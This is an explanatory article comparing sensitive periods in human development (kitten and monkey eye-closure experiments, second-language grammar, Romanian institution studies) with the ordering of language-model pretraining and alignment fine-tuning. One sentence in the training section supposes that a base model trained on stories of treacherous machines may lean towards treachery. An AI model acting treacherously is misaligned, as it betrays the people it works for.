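# Sensitive periods in human development and the ordering of pretraining and fine-tuning

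## What is a sensitive period, and what are pretraining and fine-tuning?

Some writers on artificial intelligence compare training a language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, with raising a child. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to continue text by predicting the next word or word fragment in a huge body of it. These writers liken this stage to the early experience that forms a person's character. Developers then apply alignment fine-tuning, the part of later training meant to make the model behave as they intend. On this view, the model is by then something like an adult, and developers can teach it manners after its character has already formed.

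*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should bring a model up "much like a child", with good values in the text from the very start. It warns that the window for deep alignment may have closed by the time pretraining ends, but it is a proposal and reports no experiments. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which does report experiments, makes the milder claim that tendencies a model picks up early may be hard to overwrite. It attributes this to pretraining taking up most of the computing and most of the data. That explanation depends on how much training the model gets, whereas a sensitive period depends on when the training happens. The amount of practice alone would explain why someone who has spoken Polish for thirty years and taken Spanish lessons for a month speaks better Polish.

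### Sensitive periods, plasticity and dispositions

A sensitive period is a stretch of development in which a given experience has a stronger and more lasting effect than it has before or after. For example, children who take up a new language come to sound like native speakers, while people who start as adults typically keep an accent (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha, 2025, *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*).

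A critical period is a strict sensitive period, in which missing the experience causes a permanent loss. Adults can learn a new language, but according to Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, people who never heard certain speech sounds during the critical period permanently lose the ability to tell them apart. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters a great deal for the claim about language models. If pretraining were a critical period, alignment fine-tuning could never supply what pretraining had left out. If it were only a sensitive period, fine-tuning could still do so, but with more difficulty.

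Plasticity is how readily a brain or a network changes in response to new experience or data. It can be high or low at any age, and adults still have some, since they can learn to juggle. A disposition is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. A person with an honest disposition, for example, returns extra change in a shop and also admits mistakes at work. An accent is a skill, or a by-product of one, and most textbook examples of sensitive periods concern skills and senses. The claim about language models concerns dispositions, so evidence about accents does not settle it.

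*Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods* defines a sensitive period as any stage of life in which an experience shapes a trait more than the same experience does at other stages. This definition is meant to leave the mechanism open. Saying that accents have a sensitive period therefore describes a pattern without explaining it, and several quite different causes could produce that pattern.

### How developers train a language model

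A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and fixed rules that use them to turn a passage of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment). Training changes the weights. At the start of pretraining they are random, and the predictions are worthless. The training program feeds in a passage, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes an error, −log *p*. The error is close to zero if the model expected that token and large if it did not. For each weight the program then works out the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error would rise if that weight went up slightly, and it moves the weight the other way:

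new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate sets the size of the step. With a slope of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weight by 0.005, and a learning rate of 0.001 moves it by 0.0005. Developers use refinements of this rule that follow the same principle. They choose the learning rate and usually lower it as training goes on, so that late examples adjust what the model has learned without changing it drastically.

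A falling learning rate looks much like falling plasticity, and Vogelsang and colleagues use it as a stand-in. In one of their simulations, the learning rate of an image-recognition network drops from 0.01 to 0.001 halfway through training. But a developer can raise the rate again by editing one number, while a parent has no similar way to restore a child's plasticity.

Pretraining produces a base model. *How AI gets its character*, a short tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls this a "document completer" because it continues whatever text it receives, in whatever voice fits. A persona is a character that a model can write as, and a base model has many, from the villain of a novel to a patient schoolteacher. A base model also has a pretraining prior, which is the behaviour it tends towards because of its pretraining text unless something later overrides it. For example,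 if most stories about intelligent machines in that text end in treachery, the model may lean towards treachery when it writes as one.

Some developers add midtraining, a short stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected data but keeps the same rule for changing the weights. Tice and colleagues used midtraining to give their model better text and longer passages (up to 16,384 tokens, compared with 2,048 earlier in pretraining), and they reset the learning rate when it began.

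Post-training is all the training that follows the base model, and alignment fine-tuning is one part of it. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations that show how an assistant should answer. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, a set of introductory lessons, describes this stage as structurally similar to pretraining because the model still adjusts its weights to predict text better, though the text is very different. Supervised fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and shifts them towards one persona, the assistant that users meet.

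Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, whereas the earlier stages train it to imitate text from other sources. A person or an automatic check scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from people's judgements of which answers are better.

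All of these stages act on the same weights, and later training can change any of those weights unless developers freeze part of the network. The stages differ greatly in size. Tice and colleagues published their models, which have 6.9 billion weights each, along with the amounts of training data. Their standard model was trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. Supervised fine-tuning then used 2.15 million conversations and some multiple-choice questions, which came to about 4 billion tokens over two passes. That is roughly one token for every 140 that came before. If the first 550 billion tokens took eighteen years, the next 4 billion would take just under seven weeks.

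The ratio is specific to this model. Instead of reinforcement learning, the team finished with a simpler method that learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse (270,000 pairs). Leading developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, which makes their post-training larger and more varied. Even so, pretraining in this example comes first and is far bigger, so if its effects last, either its timing or its size could be the reason.

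### Four reasons why an early experience can seem to last

Suppose the adults around a child lie to him until he is eight, and at thirty he trusts nobody. His early years seem to have had a lasting effect. This could have happened in at least four ways, and they lead to different expectations about what would help him now.

He may have passed through a **maturational window**, a biological timetable that raised his brain's plasticity in those years and then lowered it. The evidence for such timetables is good for some abilities. According to the review *The Role of GABAergic Inhibition in Ocular Dominance Plasticity*, specific molecules and cells regulate when certain sensitive periods start and stop, so these periods don't end merely because a brain area has finished learning. If a window is the cause, age should matter even when everything else is equal, and a treatment that restores plasticity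 should make the old kind of learning possible again. *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods* reports that researchers have reopened some closed sensitive periods by physiological means. This is strong evidence for a window, since such treatments don't change past experience.

**Entrenchment** makes early learning hard to change because later learning builds on it, so changing the early part would disrupt the rest. This can happen without a biological timetable. The distrustful man has chosen his friends, his job and his way of reading people's motives on the assumption that others lie, and to drop the assumption he would have to rework all of that. *Self-organizing map models of language acquisition* reviews computer models that show how entrenchment could work. In these models, a well-established first language is hard to rearrange, and words of a second language have to use structures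 that the first one built. Late learners do worse because of what they have already learned rather than because of their age.

Entrenchment predicts that people who start late will learn well if no earlier learning gets in the way, while a window predicts that they will not. Deaf people who meet their first full language late come close to this case. Cormier, Schembri and colleagues (2012), in *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers*, asked users of British Sign Language to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Among those who began signing by about age eight, later starters were less accurate. Among those who began after eight, starting age made no difference. This older group seemed to have English as a first language already, which Cormier and colleagues suggest may have helped them. So the decline in accuracy up to age eight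 looks more like a window than entrenchment.

Simulation gives similar evidence, at least for grammar. In *Input and Age‐Dependent Variation in Second Language Learning*, entrenchment alone could not reproduce every feature of the human sensitive period, and the model's learning rate also had to fall with age. A simulation can show which causes would be enough to produce a pattern, but not which ones are at work in people.

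The cause could also be **dose**, the total amount of an experience as distinct from its timing. Eight years of lying in his twenties might have left the man just as suspicious. If dose is the cause, the effect should grow with the total, and equal amounts should do equal harm at any age. Equal amounts are rare in practice, because a child who leaves a bad place later has also spent longer there. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* (Ho and King, 2021) raises this difficulty about the studies of children from Romanian institutions.

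Statistics can partly separate the effects of timing and duration. *The relationship between type, timing and duration of exposure* (Farooq, Russell and colleagues, 2024) used records of more than 22,000 British children from three long-running studies, two of which had enough detail to compare timing with duration. In both, duration mattered when a parent had mental health problems. Each additional stage of childhood in which the problem was present was associated with about 18% higher odds that the teenager would have both depression and self-harm. For other adversities timing mattered more, but the important ages were middle childhood in one study and early childhood and early adolescence in the other. A biological window should fall at the same age in both groups, so this difference is some evidence against one, though the studies also assessed the teenagers at different ages (sixteen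 in one and fourteen in the other), which may explain part of it.

Finally, the man may still be living among liars. An early experience can seem to last because it never stopped or because the surroundings stayed the same. The review *Early stress exposure* sets out a cumulative view, in which early hardship has lasting effects to the extent that later hardship sustains them. On this view, hardship confined to the first years should do limited long-term harm. The same can hold for good experiences. *On the Broader Significance of Maternal Sensitivity*, which follows children over their first fifteen years, concludes that a mother's responsiveness has an enduring effect because it is consistent, both early and later on.

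The way to test whether an early effect is permanent is to find people whose surroundings changed and see whether the effect fades. *Insights into child abuse and neglect*, which draws on the Minnesota study of child abuse and neglect, contrasts early effects that shrink towards zero with early effects that hold roughly constant. An effect that holds constant for thirty years could be permanent, but thirty years in the same surroundings would produce the same pattern, so a study has to measure the later surroundings too.

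*Life course socioeconomic position and cognitive aging in later life* (Cheng, Van Herreweghe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies relating people's education, income, occupation and wealth at different ages to their mental abilities after 45. To count as evidence for a critical period, a study had to find that only childhood circumstances mattered and that their link to later mental ability did not shrink after adjusting for later circumstances. The review found no support for a critical period, but it did find support for a sensitive period (the link shrinks but remains), for accumulation over a lifetime, and for a chain in which a poor childhood leads to less schooling and so to worse circumstances later. The same data can fit all three of these explanations because their criteria overlap. The explanations can also hold together in real life, and evidence for one seldom rules out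 the others.

All four can apply to a language model, and developers can run experiments on a model that nobody could run on a child. Even the fourth has a counterpart, because developers usually shuffle the pretraining text at random, as Aydin and colleagues note, so a model is trained on the same mix of text from the first week to the last.

| Explanation | Possible cause in a language model | Experiment that would single it out |
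|---|---|---|
| Maturational window | The learning rate falls on a schedule. | Teach the same lesson late, with the learning rate back at its early value. The lesson should now take as well as it would have done early. |
| Entrenchment | Abilities that the model learns later depend on what it learned early. | Hold the learning rate constant and train the early lesson away. Abilities that came after it should suffer too. |
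| Dose | Pretraining supplies far more tokens than anything after it. | Give one copy of the model a fixed number of tokens early and another copy the same number late. The two should end up alike. |
| Unchanged surroundings | Similar text keeps arriving until pretraining ends. | Teach the lesson early, then remove all text of that kind from the rest of training. The effect should fade. |

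## How does a sensitive period open and close in the brain?

The best evidence for a maturational window comes from studies of vision. Experimenters can close an animal's eye at a chosen age, reopen it later and record how the brain's cells respond, which lets them vary the age while keeping other conditions the same. Nobody can run such experiments on children learning a language, and the evidence there is more disputed.

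### Closing one eye

In the early 1960s the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel stitched shut one eyelid of young kittens. The closed lid let through some light but no shapes. Wiesel reported in his Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (1981), that kittens with an eye closed for their first three months were blind in it. Nothing in the eye explained this, and the relay station between eye and cortex still responded briskly. The problem was in the visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that analyses images. In a normal cat 84% of the cells there respond to either eye, according to Mitchell and Maurer's review, *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited* (2022). After early closure, very few cells responded to the deprived eye.

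Hubel and Wiesel closed one eye of a single adult cat for three months and found no change. They also relied on a single cat to estimate that kittens stop being susceptible at about three months. That cat had an eye closed from four months of age, but it then spent over a year with both eyes open before it was examined and may have recovered. Later experiments put the end of susceptibility at about one year. Mitchell and Maurer stress that even this figure comes from small groups. Closure had some effect in a group of six cats when it began at eight or nine months, and no significant effect in a group of four when it began at twelve months.

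Experiments on monkeys more clearly separate the effect of age from that of the length of deprivation. One team closed one eye of each of eleven macaques for eighteen months, starting at different ages. Sharpness of sight in the two eyes differed about a hundredfold when closure began by five months of age, sixfold when it began at six months, and very little when it began after one year. Since every closure lasted equally long, the difference must come from age. In Wiesel's own monkeys, twelve days of closure starting in the second week of life changed the cortex about as much as months of closure did, whereas a year and a half of closure caused no obvious change in a six-year-old.

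Some babies are born with a cataract, a clouding of the lens that blocks shapes much as a stitched lid does. Surgeons can remove it, but sight in that eye often stays poor. Adults who have had cataracts for many years see normally after surgery, and Wiesel thought this was because their critical period had ended before the cataracts formed. Babies with a cataract in one eye do better if they have surgery in the first six to eight weeks, and a cataract that forms in the first ten years or so can cause lasting vision loss. The damage may also show up late. Babies who have early surgery and then wear a patch over the good eye for much of the day can reach normal sharpness by their first birthday but fall behind other children from about the age of two.

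Patching is also the standard treatment for a lazy eye (amblyopia), weak sight in an eye that had a blurred or misaligned view early in life. Experiments on kittens show why age matters. When experimenters opened the closed eye at five weeks and closed the other for nine weeks, the cortex switched completely to the newly opened eye. The same procedure starting at fourteen weeks had no effect. The eye specialist Claude Worth, who described 1,729 children with lazy eyes, wrote in 1929 that treatment was "seldom successful" after the age of seven, and doctors long took this as a firm limit.

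Human vision has a sensitive period, but for some functions it may not be a critical period in the strict sense. Adults with a lazy eye who lose the use of the good eye sometimes see better with the weak one. In small studies, training with action video games typically improves the vision of adults with a lazy eye by a line or two on the eye chart, though the gains have been smaller in randomised trials. In one study, seven adults who had been born with cataracts in both eyes played such a game for forty hours. Most of them improved and still had the gains nine months later, but none reached normal vision. By contrast, five of eight cats lost all sight of shapes in an eye that had been kept closed from about the time their eyes first opened until they were at least eight months old.

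### Competition, inhibition and brakes

A closed eye goes blind partly because the other eye is open, not from disuse alone. Hubel and Wiesel closed one eye in some kittens and both eyes in others for the same length of time. In the kittens with both eyes closed, cells in the cortex were less responsive than usual, but they responded far better than cells did to the closed eye of a kitten whose other eye was open.

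The reason seems to be that the two eyes compete for the same cells. Nerve fibres carrying signals from each eye end in alternating bands in the cortex, which are about half a millimetre wide in a normal monkey. Wiesel found that after one eye had been closed for many months, the open eye's bands had spread and the closed eye's had shrunk to thin strips between them. Connections that carry clear signals spread into the space of those that carry little. People show signs of the same competition. Some patients who have had a cataract removed from one eye later go blind in the good eye, and sight in the treated eye then becomes much better.

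For more complex kinds of vision, blocking both eyes does more harm than blocking one. Children born with cataracts in both eyes later need a signal 4.9 times as strong as normal to tell which way a field of dots is drifting, compared with 1.5 times for children born with a cataract in one eye. Mitchell and Maurer suspect that when neither eye sends input, hearing takes over some of the cortex that would have served sight.

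This competition begins in earnest some time after birth, around when inhibitory connections mature. These connections use a chemical called GABA to make other cells less likely to fire. The competition probably depends on inhibition because a cell with little of it fires at almost any input, so sharp and blurred signals affect the cell in much the same way. Once inhibition is stronger, weak and poorly timed signals no longer make the cell fire, and the open eye's connections start to win.

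The sensitive period ends partly because the balance between excitation and inhibition shifts again, and partly because the brain produces more of certain molecules, which researchers call brakes, that together reduce plasticity. Some of these are found in perineuronal nets, mesh-like coats that form around inhibitory cells. Others are proteins in myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, and another is Lynx1, a protein that dampens the effect of the signalling chemical acetylcholine. Most of this detail comes from mice and rats, in which closing an eye has a much smaller effect than in cats or monkeys.

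The timetable depends on experience as well as age. In kittens that live in total darkness from birth, the whole period runs more slowly, and they remain susceptible to eye closure for longer. Stitching both eyes shut does not have this effect, apparently because some light still gets in and keeps the cells active.

### Age and grammar

People who start a second language young usually end up better at it, but we cannot tell from final skill alone when the ability to learn declines. Suppose that this ability collapsed at fifteen and that mastering a language took ten years. Someone who started at six would have only nine years to learn and would fall slightly short, and someone who started at seven would fall further short. Final skill would begin to drop for people who started after five, even though the ability to learn stayed the same until fifteen.

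To get round this, researchers have to separate the effects of current age, starting age and years of practice, which takes a very large sample. *A critical period for second language acquisition* (Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker, 2018) reported results from an online quiz that guessed people's native language and dialect from their judgements about English sentences. The quiz collected usable answers from 669,498 people. Their scores were based on 95 of its questions, which covered points such as word order, tense and agreement.

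The researchers fitted a learning formula to the scores. As long as a person's learning rate stays the same, it comes to this:

grammar knowledge = 1 − e^(−E × r × years since starting)

Knowledge runs from 0 to 1. The learning rate, *r*, stands for plasticity, and *E* is the person's exposure to English relative to someone who grew up speaking only English. With *E* at 1 and *r* at 0.1, knowledge would reach 0.63 after ten years and 0.95 after thirty. The researchers then let *r* start falling at any age, gently or steeply. In the version that fitted best, *r* stayed level until age 17.4 and then declined. This version accounted for 89% of the variation in the scores, compared with 66% for a version in which *r* never changed.

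Because grammar takes so long to learn, people had to start by about age ten to twelve to reach the level of native speakers, who kept improving until about thirty. Immigrants who began in their late twenties still learned enough to eventually outscore the youngest native speakers in the sample, who were about seven. *A theoretically driven and empirically grounded calculation for language dominance*, which includes a replication of the 2018 result, puts the ceiling for people who start after eighteen at about 80% of the maximum.

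Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, added new quiz-takers for a total of 1,131,401. They also weighted questions by how much each reveals about a person's grammar, and used a more flexible curve in case the original formula had made the decline look sharper than it was. All four versions of their analysis put the start of the decline at about eighteen. This agreement supports the calculations, but the data come from the same quiz, which covers only English, and participants were not randomly assigned to start learning early or late.

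van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, disagree with the idea of a single cut-off. They reanalysed the 2018 data separately for each type of learner. For people who grew up with English, alone or alongside another language, and for those who moved early to an English-speaking country, a smooth curve fitted better than one with a break. Only later immigrants and people learning English abroad showed a break, at 19.0 and 18.6 years, and van der Slik and colleagues put it down to schooling.

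That reading is plausible because many people abroad learn English mainly in lessons, which tend to stop at about eighteen. The 2018 formula gives each group a single value of *E* for life. If people encounter less English after leaving school, the formula will therefore show a fall in *r* instead, and reduced exposure will look like a loss of plasticity. Chen and Hartshorne's more flexible curve doesn't remove this problem, because it still estimates one age of decline for everyone.

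Studies of accents also find no clear break. *It's input that matters most, not age* reports that the later people move to a new country, the stronger their accent, with no jump at about thirteen, the age at which some versions of the critical-period idea predict one. Italians who moved at eighteen had noticeably different accents from those who moved at twenty-six. Even people who moved at six had an accent, and its strength depended on how often they still spoke Italian.

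Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney (2023), in *Expanding the emergentist Account*, attribute the effects of age on language learning to entrenchment, exposure, motivation and social life, and reject a single biological switch. They cite evidence that pupils aged fifteen to seventeen at English-medium schools improved faster than younger pupils over the first two years. A laboratory study, *Developmental changes in brain activation during novel grammar learning in 8-25-year-olds*, likewise found that people got better at picking up an unfamiliar grammar until age fifteen or sixteen and then levelled off. But Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney accept that quick early progress may come from deliberate study and from knowing a first language well, both of which could hide a decline in plasticity.

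It is well established that people who start learning a language young tend to end up with better grammar. It is much less certain that the ability to learn grammar drops sharply at about eighteen for biological reasons. The results for late learners of British Sign Language are harder to explain by schooling, so they are probably better evidence that biology plays some part.

### Reopening a closed period

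If molecular brakes help to end a sensitive period, releasing them should bring it back. Ten days in total darkness make an adult rat's cortex susceptible to eye closure again, and also undo much of the damage from an eye closed since infancy. Darkness may work partly by changing the levels of the brake molecules. In one experiment, kittens that had an eye closed for a week at one month of age spent ten days in the dark about two months later, and their weak eye reached normal sharpness in about a week. The same treatment does nothing in adult cats. It stops working abruptly between 186 and 191 days of age, so results from adult rats may not hold in other adult animals.

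Drugs can have a similar effect, according to *Critical Period Plasticity as a Framework for Psychedelic-Assisted Psychotherapy* (Lepow, Morishita and Yehuda, 2021). Adult rats with a lazy eye regained full sight after long treatment with fluoxetine (the antidepressant sold as Prozac) if they also had the kind of visual therapy that normally works only in young animals. Fluoxetine reduced inhibition in the cortex, which made the cells changeable again. The anaesthetic ketamine reopens the same period, and Lepow and colleagues also list valproate, an epilepsy drug. In this account, the drug lets experience reshape the cortex, but sight returns only if the right experience follows.

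No drug has yet done this for human eyesight. Mitchell and Maurer report that approved drugs that act on the relevant molecules in mice have so far failed to improve visual training or the treatment of lazy eye in people. Such trials are the most direct test of whether the animal findings carry over to humans.

Other experiments on mice study fear, which is closer to a disposition. Mice can learn to fear a signal that comes before a shock, and then learn that the signal has become harmless. In young mice this later learning can remove the fear for good, but in adults the fear usually returns. The loss of fear does last in adults if they learn that the signal is harmless while on ketamine or an antidepressant of the same type as fluoxetine.

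Young mice also learn more readily than adults to value the company of other mice. In a 2021 review of the field, Lepow and colleagues describe an experiment in which MDMA (ecstasy) restored this learning in adult mice. They count MDMA as a psychedelic, though the category is loose. The drug worked only when the mice were with others while on it, and cocaine did not have the same effect. At the time, the case that a social sensitive period could be reopened rested on this one study. They knew of no link between the mechanism in this experiment and the one in vision, and of no test that could detect a reopened period in humans.

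### Different abilities, different timetables

A single brain area can have several sensitive periods. In one experiment on kittens, researchers closed one eye and showed the other only stripes moving in one direction. They then swapped the eyes and reversed the direction. Most cells ended up preferring the eye that had been open last but the direction the kitten had seen first. The sensitive period for direction had already ended, at about six weeks, while the period for eye preference was still open.

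Human vision varies just as much. Mitchell and Maurer compare the ages at which losing sight in an eye does lasting damage to a visual ability with the ages at which that ability is normally mature.

| Visual ability | When deprivation does lasting damage | When the ability is normally mature |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the overall direction of many moving dots | Birth to about 1 year | 12 years |
| Following moving patterns equally well in both directions | Birth to 18 months | About 2 years |
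| Sharpness of sight | Birth to about 10 years | 6 to 7 years |

The first ability keeps improving for eleven years after it stops being vulnerable, while sharpness of sight stays vulnerable for several years after it matures. The age at which an ability finishes developing is therefore a poor guide to when its sensitive period ends.

Proposed end points for the sensitive period for language vary as widely. *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* lists suggestions from twelve months, for speech sounds, to eighteen years. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019) describes cascades of overlapping sensitive periods, in which events during one period limit how far later experience can reshape the brain.

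Emotional and social development probably has sensitive periods too, but scientists know far less about how they open and close. Nelson and colleagues think there is a sensitive period for forming a secure attachment to a caregiver, and the strongest human evidence for this comes from children who grew up in institutions. Lepow and colleagues suggest that attachment, the control of emotion and the understanding of other people have separate but overlapping sensitive periods, but say that the biology behind them is largely unexplained. Researchers studying emotion and social life in animals have measured fear and attraction to company, which are much simpler than human honesty or cruelty.

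## Does severe early deprivation leave marks that later care cannot remove?

Two long-running studies of children who began life in Romanian institutions provide the strongest human evidence that early experience shapes social and emotional life. Staff there gave the children almost no individual care. Some of the children then moved to good families in Bucharest or Britain. Because this changed nearly everything around them, continued deprivation can hardly explain any lasting effects.

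### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is the only randomised trial to compare foster care with care in an institution. The researchers screened 187 children aged 6 to 31 months in the city's six institutions for young children and left out 51 whose medical conditions severely affected their development. Parents had abandoned the other 136 at birth or soon after. The researchers drew the children's numbers from a hat to assign half of them to foster families and half to "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution.

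In an AJP Audio interview about the trial, *Dr. Lucy King and Dr. Kathryn Humphreys* (2023), the researchers explain why they needed to assign children at random. Adoptive families may pick children who are already doing better than the others, and those children's later success would then look like an effect of family life.

Romania had hardly any foster care at the time, so the team recruited, paid and supervised 56 foster families. Its social workers encouraged the foster parents to commit emotionally to the child. The children joined these families when they were between 7 and 33 months old, at an average age of just under 23 months. The trial formally ended when they were four and a half, and the Romanian government took over the foster care. The team never kept a child in an institution for the sake of the study, and by the age of 18 all but 13 of the usual-care group had moved to families.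 The long-term results therefore mostly compare children who got a carefully supported family early with children who got some kind of family later.

King and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project*, pooled 7,088 test scores and symptom ratings for 130 of the children, from the age of two and a half to about eighteen. To keep the two groups comparable, they compared the children by the group they were randomly assigned to, regardless of where they lived later. The table gives the average difference that foster care made, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. On IQ tests, one standard deviation is 15 points in the general population, so a difference of 0.39 would be about six points.

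| Outcome | Effect of foster care (range of uncertainty) |
|---|---|
| IQ | +0.39 (0.16 to 0.63) |
| Physical size | +0.28 (0.07 to 0.48) |
| Brain electrical activity | +0.06 (−0.16 to 0.29) |
| Symptoms of reactive attachment disorder (seldom seeking comfort from a caregiver) | −0.61 (−0.81 to −0.39) |
| Symptoms of disinhibited social engagement (being too friendly with strangers) | −0.35 (−0.56 to −0.15) |
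| Anxiety and low mood | −0.22 (−0.42 to −0.03) |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | −0.15 (−0.32 to 0.05) |
| Symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | −0.05 (−0.24 to 0.15) |

Most of these differences were there by 30 months and stayed about the same size into late adolescence. The exceptions were aggression and rule-breaking, on which foster care had almost no effect in young children but a clear effect in teenagers. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* that the foster care group also had better everyday life skills 16 years on, and that the quality of care the children had received statistically accounted for this difference.

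Most of the symptom ratings came from the children's caregivers, and foster parents may describe a child more kindly than institution staff do. IQ tests don't rely on caregivers' ratings, so the gain in IQ is the firmer result, even though the programme set out to improve relationships. Foster care did not bring full recovery. At age eight, according to Ho and King, both groups had less grey matter (the brain tissue containing most nerve cell bodies) than children who had never lived in an institution, but the white matter connecting brain areas had recovered in the foster care group.

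### How firm are the cut-off ages?

Nelson and colleagues used the trial to look for sensitive periods. They examined how the foster care children's outcomes varied with their age when they joined a family, and reported the age up to which foster care had its greatest effect.

| Outcome | Foster care helped most if it began by |
|---|---|
| Repetitive movements; physical growth | 12 months |
| Speaking and understanding speech | 15 months |
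| Social skills at age eight, as rated by teachers | 20 months |
| Security of attachment to the caregiver | 24 months |
| IQ at four and a half | 24 months |
| Release of the stress hormone cortisol at age twelve | 24 months |

Foster care also improved psychiatric symptoms and competence with other children, but Nelson and colleagues found no cut-off age for these gains. Social skills, which are much the same thing as competence with other children, did have a cut-off of 20 months, so whether a cut-off appears can evidently depend on the measure.

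Every cut-off is uncertain because the groups are small. Splitting the 68 children evenly gives two groups of 34, and the margin of error on the difference between their averages is about half a standard deviation either way, which is more than the whole effect of foster care on IQ. A cut-off at 12 months is even less certain. Even if the children's ages at placement had been evenly spread, only about 13 would have joined a family by then, and the high average age suggests there were fewer.

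The method can also produce a cut-off where none exists. Suppose an outcome gets worse by the same amount with every month of delay, and the children's ages at placement are spread evenly between 6 and 33 months. If researchers split the children at 12 months, the early group has an average age of 9 months and the late group 22.5, a gap of 13.5 months. If they split them at 24 months, the averages are 15 and 28.5, which is the same gap. Every split gives the same expected difference in outcome, so which one looks largest depends on chance. Splits near the middle are also the most likely to reach statistical significance, because groups of equal size give the most precise comparison. Nine of the thirteen cut-offs that Nelson and colleagues list are at 20 or 24 months, close to the average age at placement. Some of those may mark real changes in plasticity, but a steady decline would produce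 a similar list.

The pooled analysis by King and colleagues treats age at placement as continuous instead of using cut-offs. Children who joined a family earlier did better on IQ, growth and brain activity taken together, but the link weakened as they grew up. On the scale of the analysis, it was −0.23 at 42 months, −0.18 at eight years and −0.09 at sixteen, when it could no longer be distinguished from zero. Psychiatric symptoms had a weak link with age at placement in early childhood and none later. Children were randomly assigned to foster care or usual care, but their age at placement was not randomized, so these results are correlations, unlike the comparison between the two groups.

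Part of the early advantage may reflect time spent in a family. At 42 months, a child who had moved at 8 months had lived with a family for 34 months, and one who had moved at 32 months for only 10. By age 16, they had lived with families for about 15 and 13 years. If recovery takes time, a gap between them should appear at first and then close, whether or not a sensitive period had ended.

Nelson and colleagues had already seen the IQ gap disappear by age eight. They suggest that the brain may develop the same ability by other routes, and that deprivation may prolong a sensitive period, as darkness does in kittens. But they found cut-offs for some measures at age twelve, including the cortisol response, which the pooled analysis did not cover. King and colleagues warn against concluding that early placement is unimportant, because every child in the foster care group had a family by 33 months.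 The trial therefore cannot show what happens to children who first get a family at six or ten.

Staying with the same foster family mattered more as the children grew older. By the last assessment, 37 of the 65 children in the foster care group had left their original foster family. In early and middle childhood, these children did about as well as those who stayed. In adolescence, those who had stayed scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the cognitive and physical measures and had fewer psychiatric symptoms. The two groups were similar at the start of the trial, but a child's difficult behaviour may still have helped end a placement.

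### The English and Romanian Adoptees study

After Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime fell in 1989, British families adopted children from Romanian institutions where most had lived with extremely poor hygiene, too little food and hardly any attention or stimulation. The English and Romanian Adoptees study has followed 165 of these children, who reached Britain at ages between two weeks and 43 months. It compares them with 52 children born in Britain and placed with adoptive families before six months of age. Because almost no child left the institutions before the regime fell, a child's age at that time largely determined how long the child had been there. This makes it less likely that the healthiest children left first.

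Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, report how the adoptees had fared at ages 6, 11, 15 and 22 to 25. They compared 67 adoptees who had spent less than six months in an institution, including 21 who came straight from their own homes, with 98 who had spent longer. They chose the six-month cutoff because earlier analyses had shown a jump in risk among children with six to twelve months of deprivation. The short-stay group had about as few problems as the British adoptees.

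Symptoms of autism, excessive friendliness with strangers, and inattention with overactivity were common in the long-stay group at six and still common in adulthood. Of the three, friendliness with strangers is the closest to a disposition. The adoptive families were mostly stable and well off, and only one adoption broke down, so poor later care is an unlikely explanation. As adults, 36% of the long-stay group were unemployed, compared with 14% of the British adoptees. Between the ages of 15 and 23, 43% had used mental health services, compared with about 10% of the British adoptees.

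At six, far more of the long-stay group than of the British adoptees had an IQ below 80, but by adulthood the rates no longer differed. Recovery was not complete, however, because in the smaller group of adoptees who later had brain scans, the Romanian adults' average IQ was still about 11 points lower than the British adults'.

Anxiety and depression, by contrast, were almost equally common in the groups at six, but by their early twenties people in the long-stay group had three to four times the rate of emotional problems. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* (2020) traces this difference to childhood problems with attention and social behaviour, which led to unemployment and poor friendships around the start of adulthood, and then to low mood. If this is right, help with work and friendships might prevent some of the low mood.

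The researchers also asked about dishonesty, fighting and defiance, which are closer to what people usually mean by bad character. When the children were six, parents reported no more of these in the long-stay group than among the British adoptees. By adulthood, parents reported more in the long-stay group, but the adoptees' own answers did not differ between the two groups at any age.

Fifteen people, about a fifth of the long-stay group, had none of the measured problems at any age, while a quarter had at least one problem at every assessment. Prolonged deprivation therefore greatly raised the risk of lasting harm but did not make it inevitable. About a quarter of the adoptees had dropped out of the study by adulthood, though Sonuga-Barke and colleagues found little sign that this distorted the results.

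In *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* (2020), Mackes, Golm and colleagues scanned 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the British ones in their twenties. The Romanian adoptees' brains were 8.57% smaller on average, and each extra month in an institution was associated with a further reduction of 3 cubic centimetres, or 0.27%. Smaller brain volume statistically accounted for much of the gap in IQ and some of the difference in ADHD symptoms.

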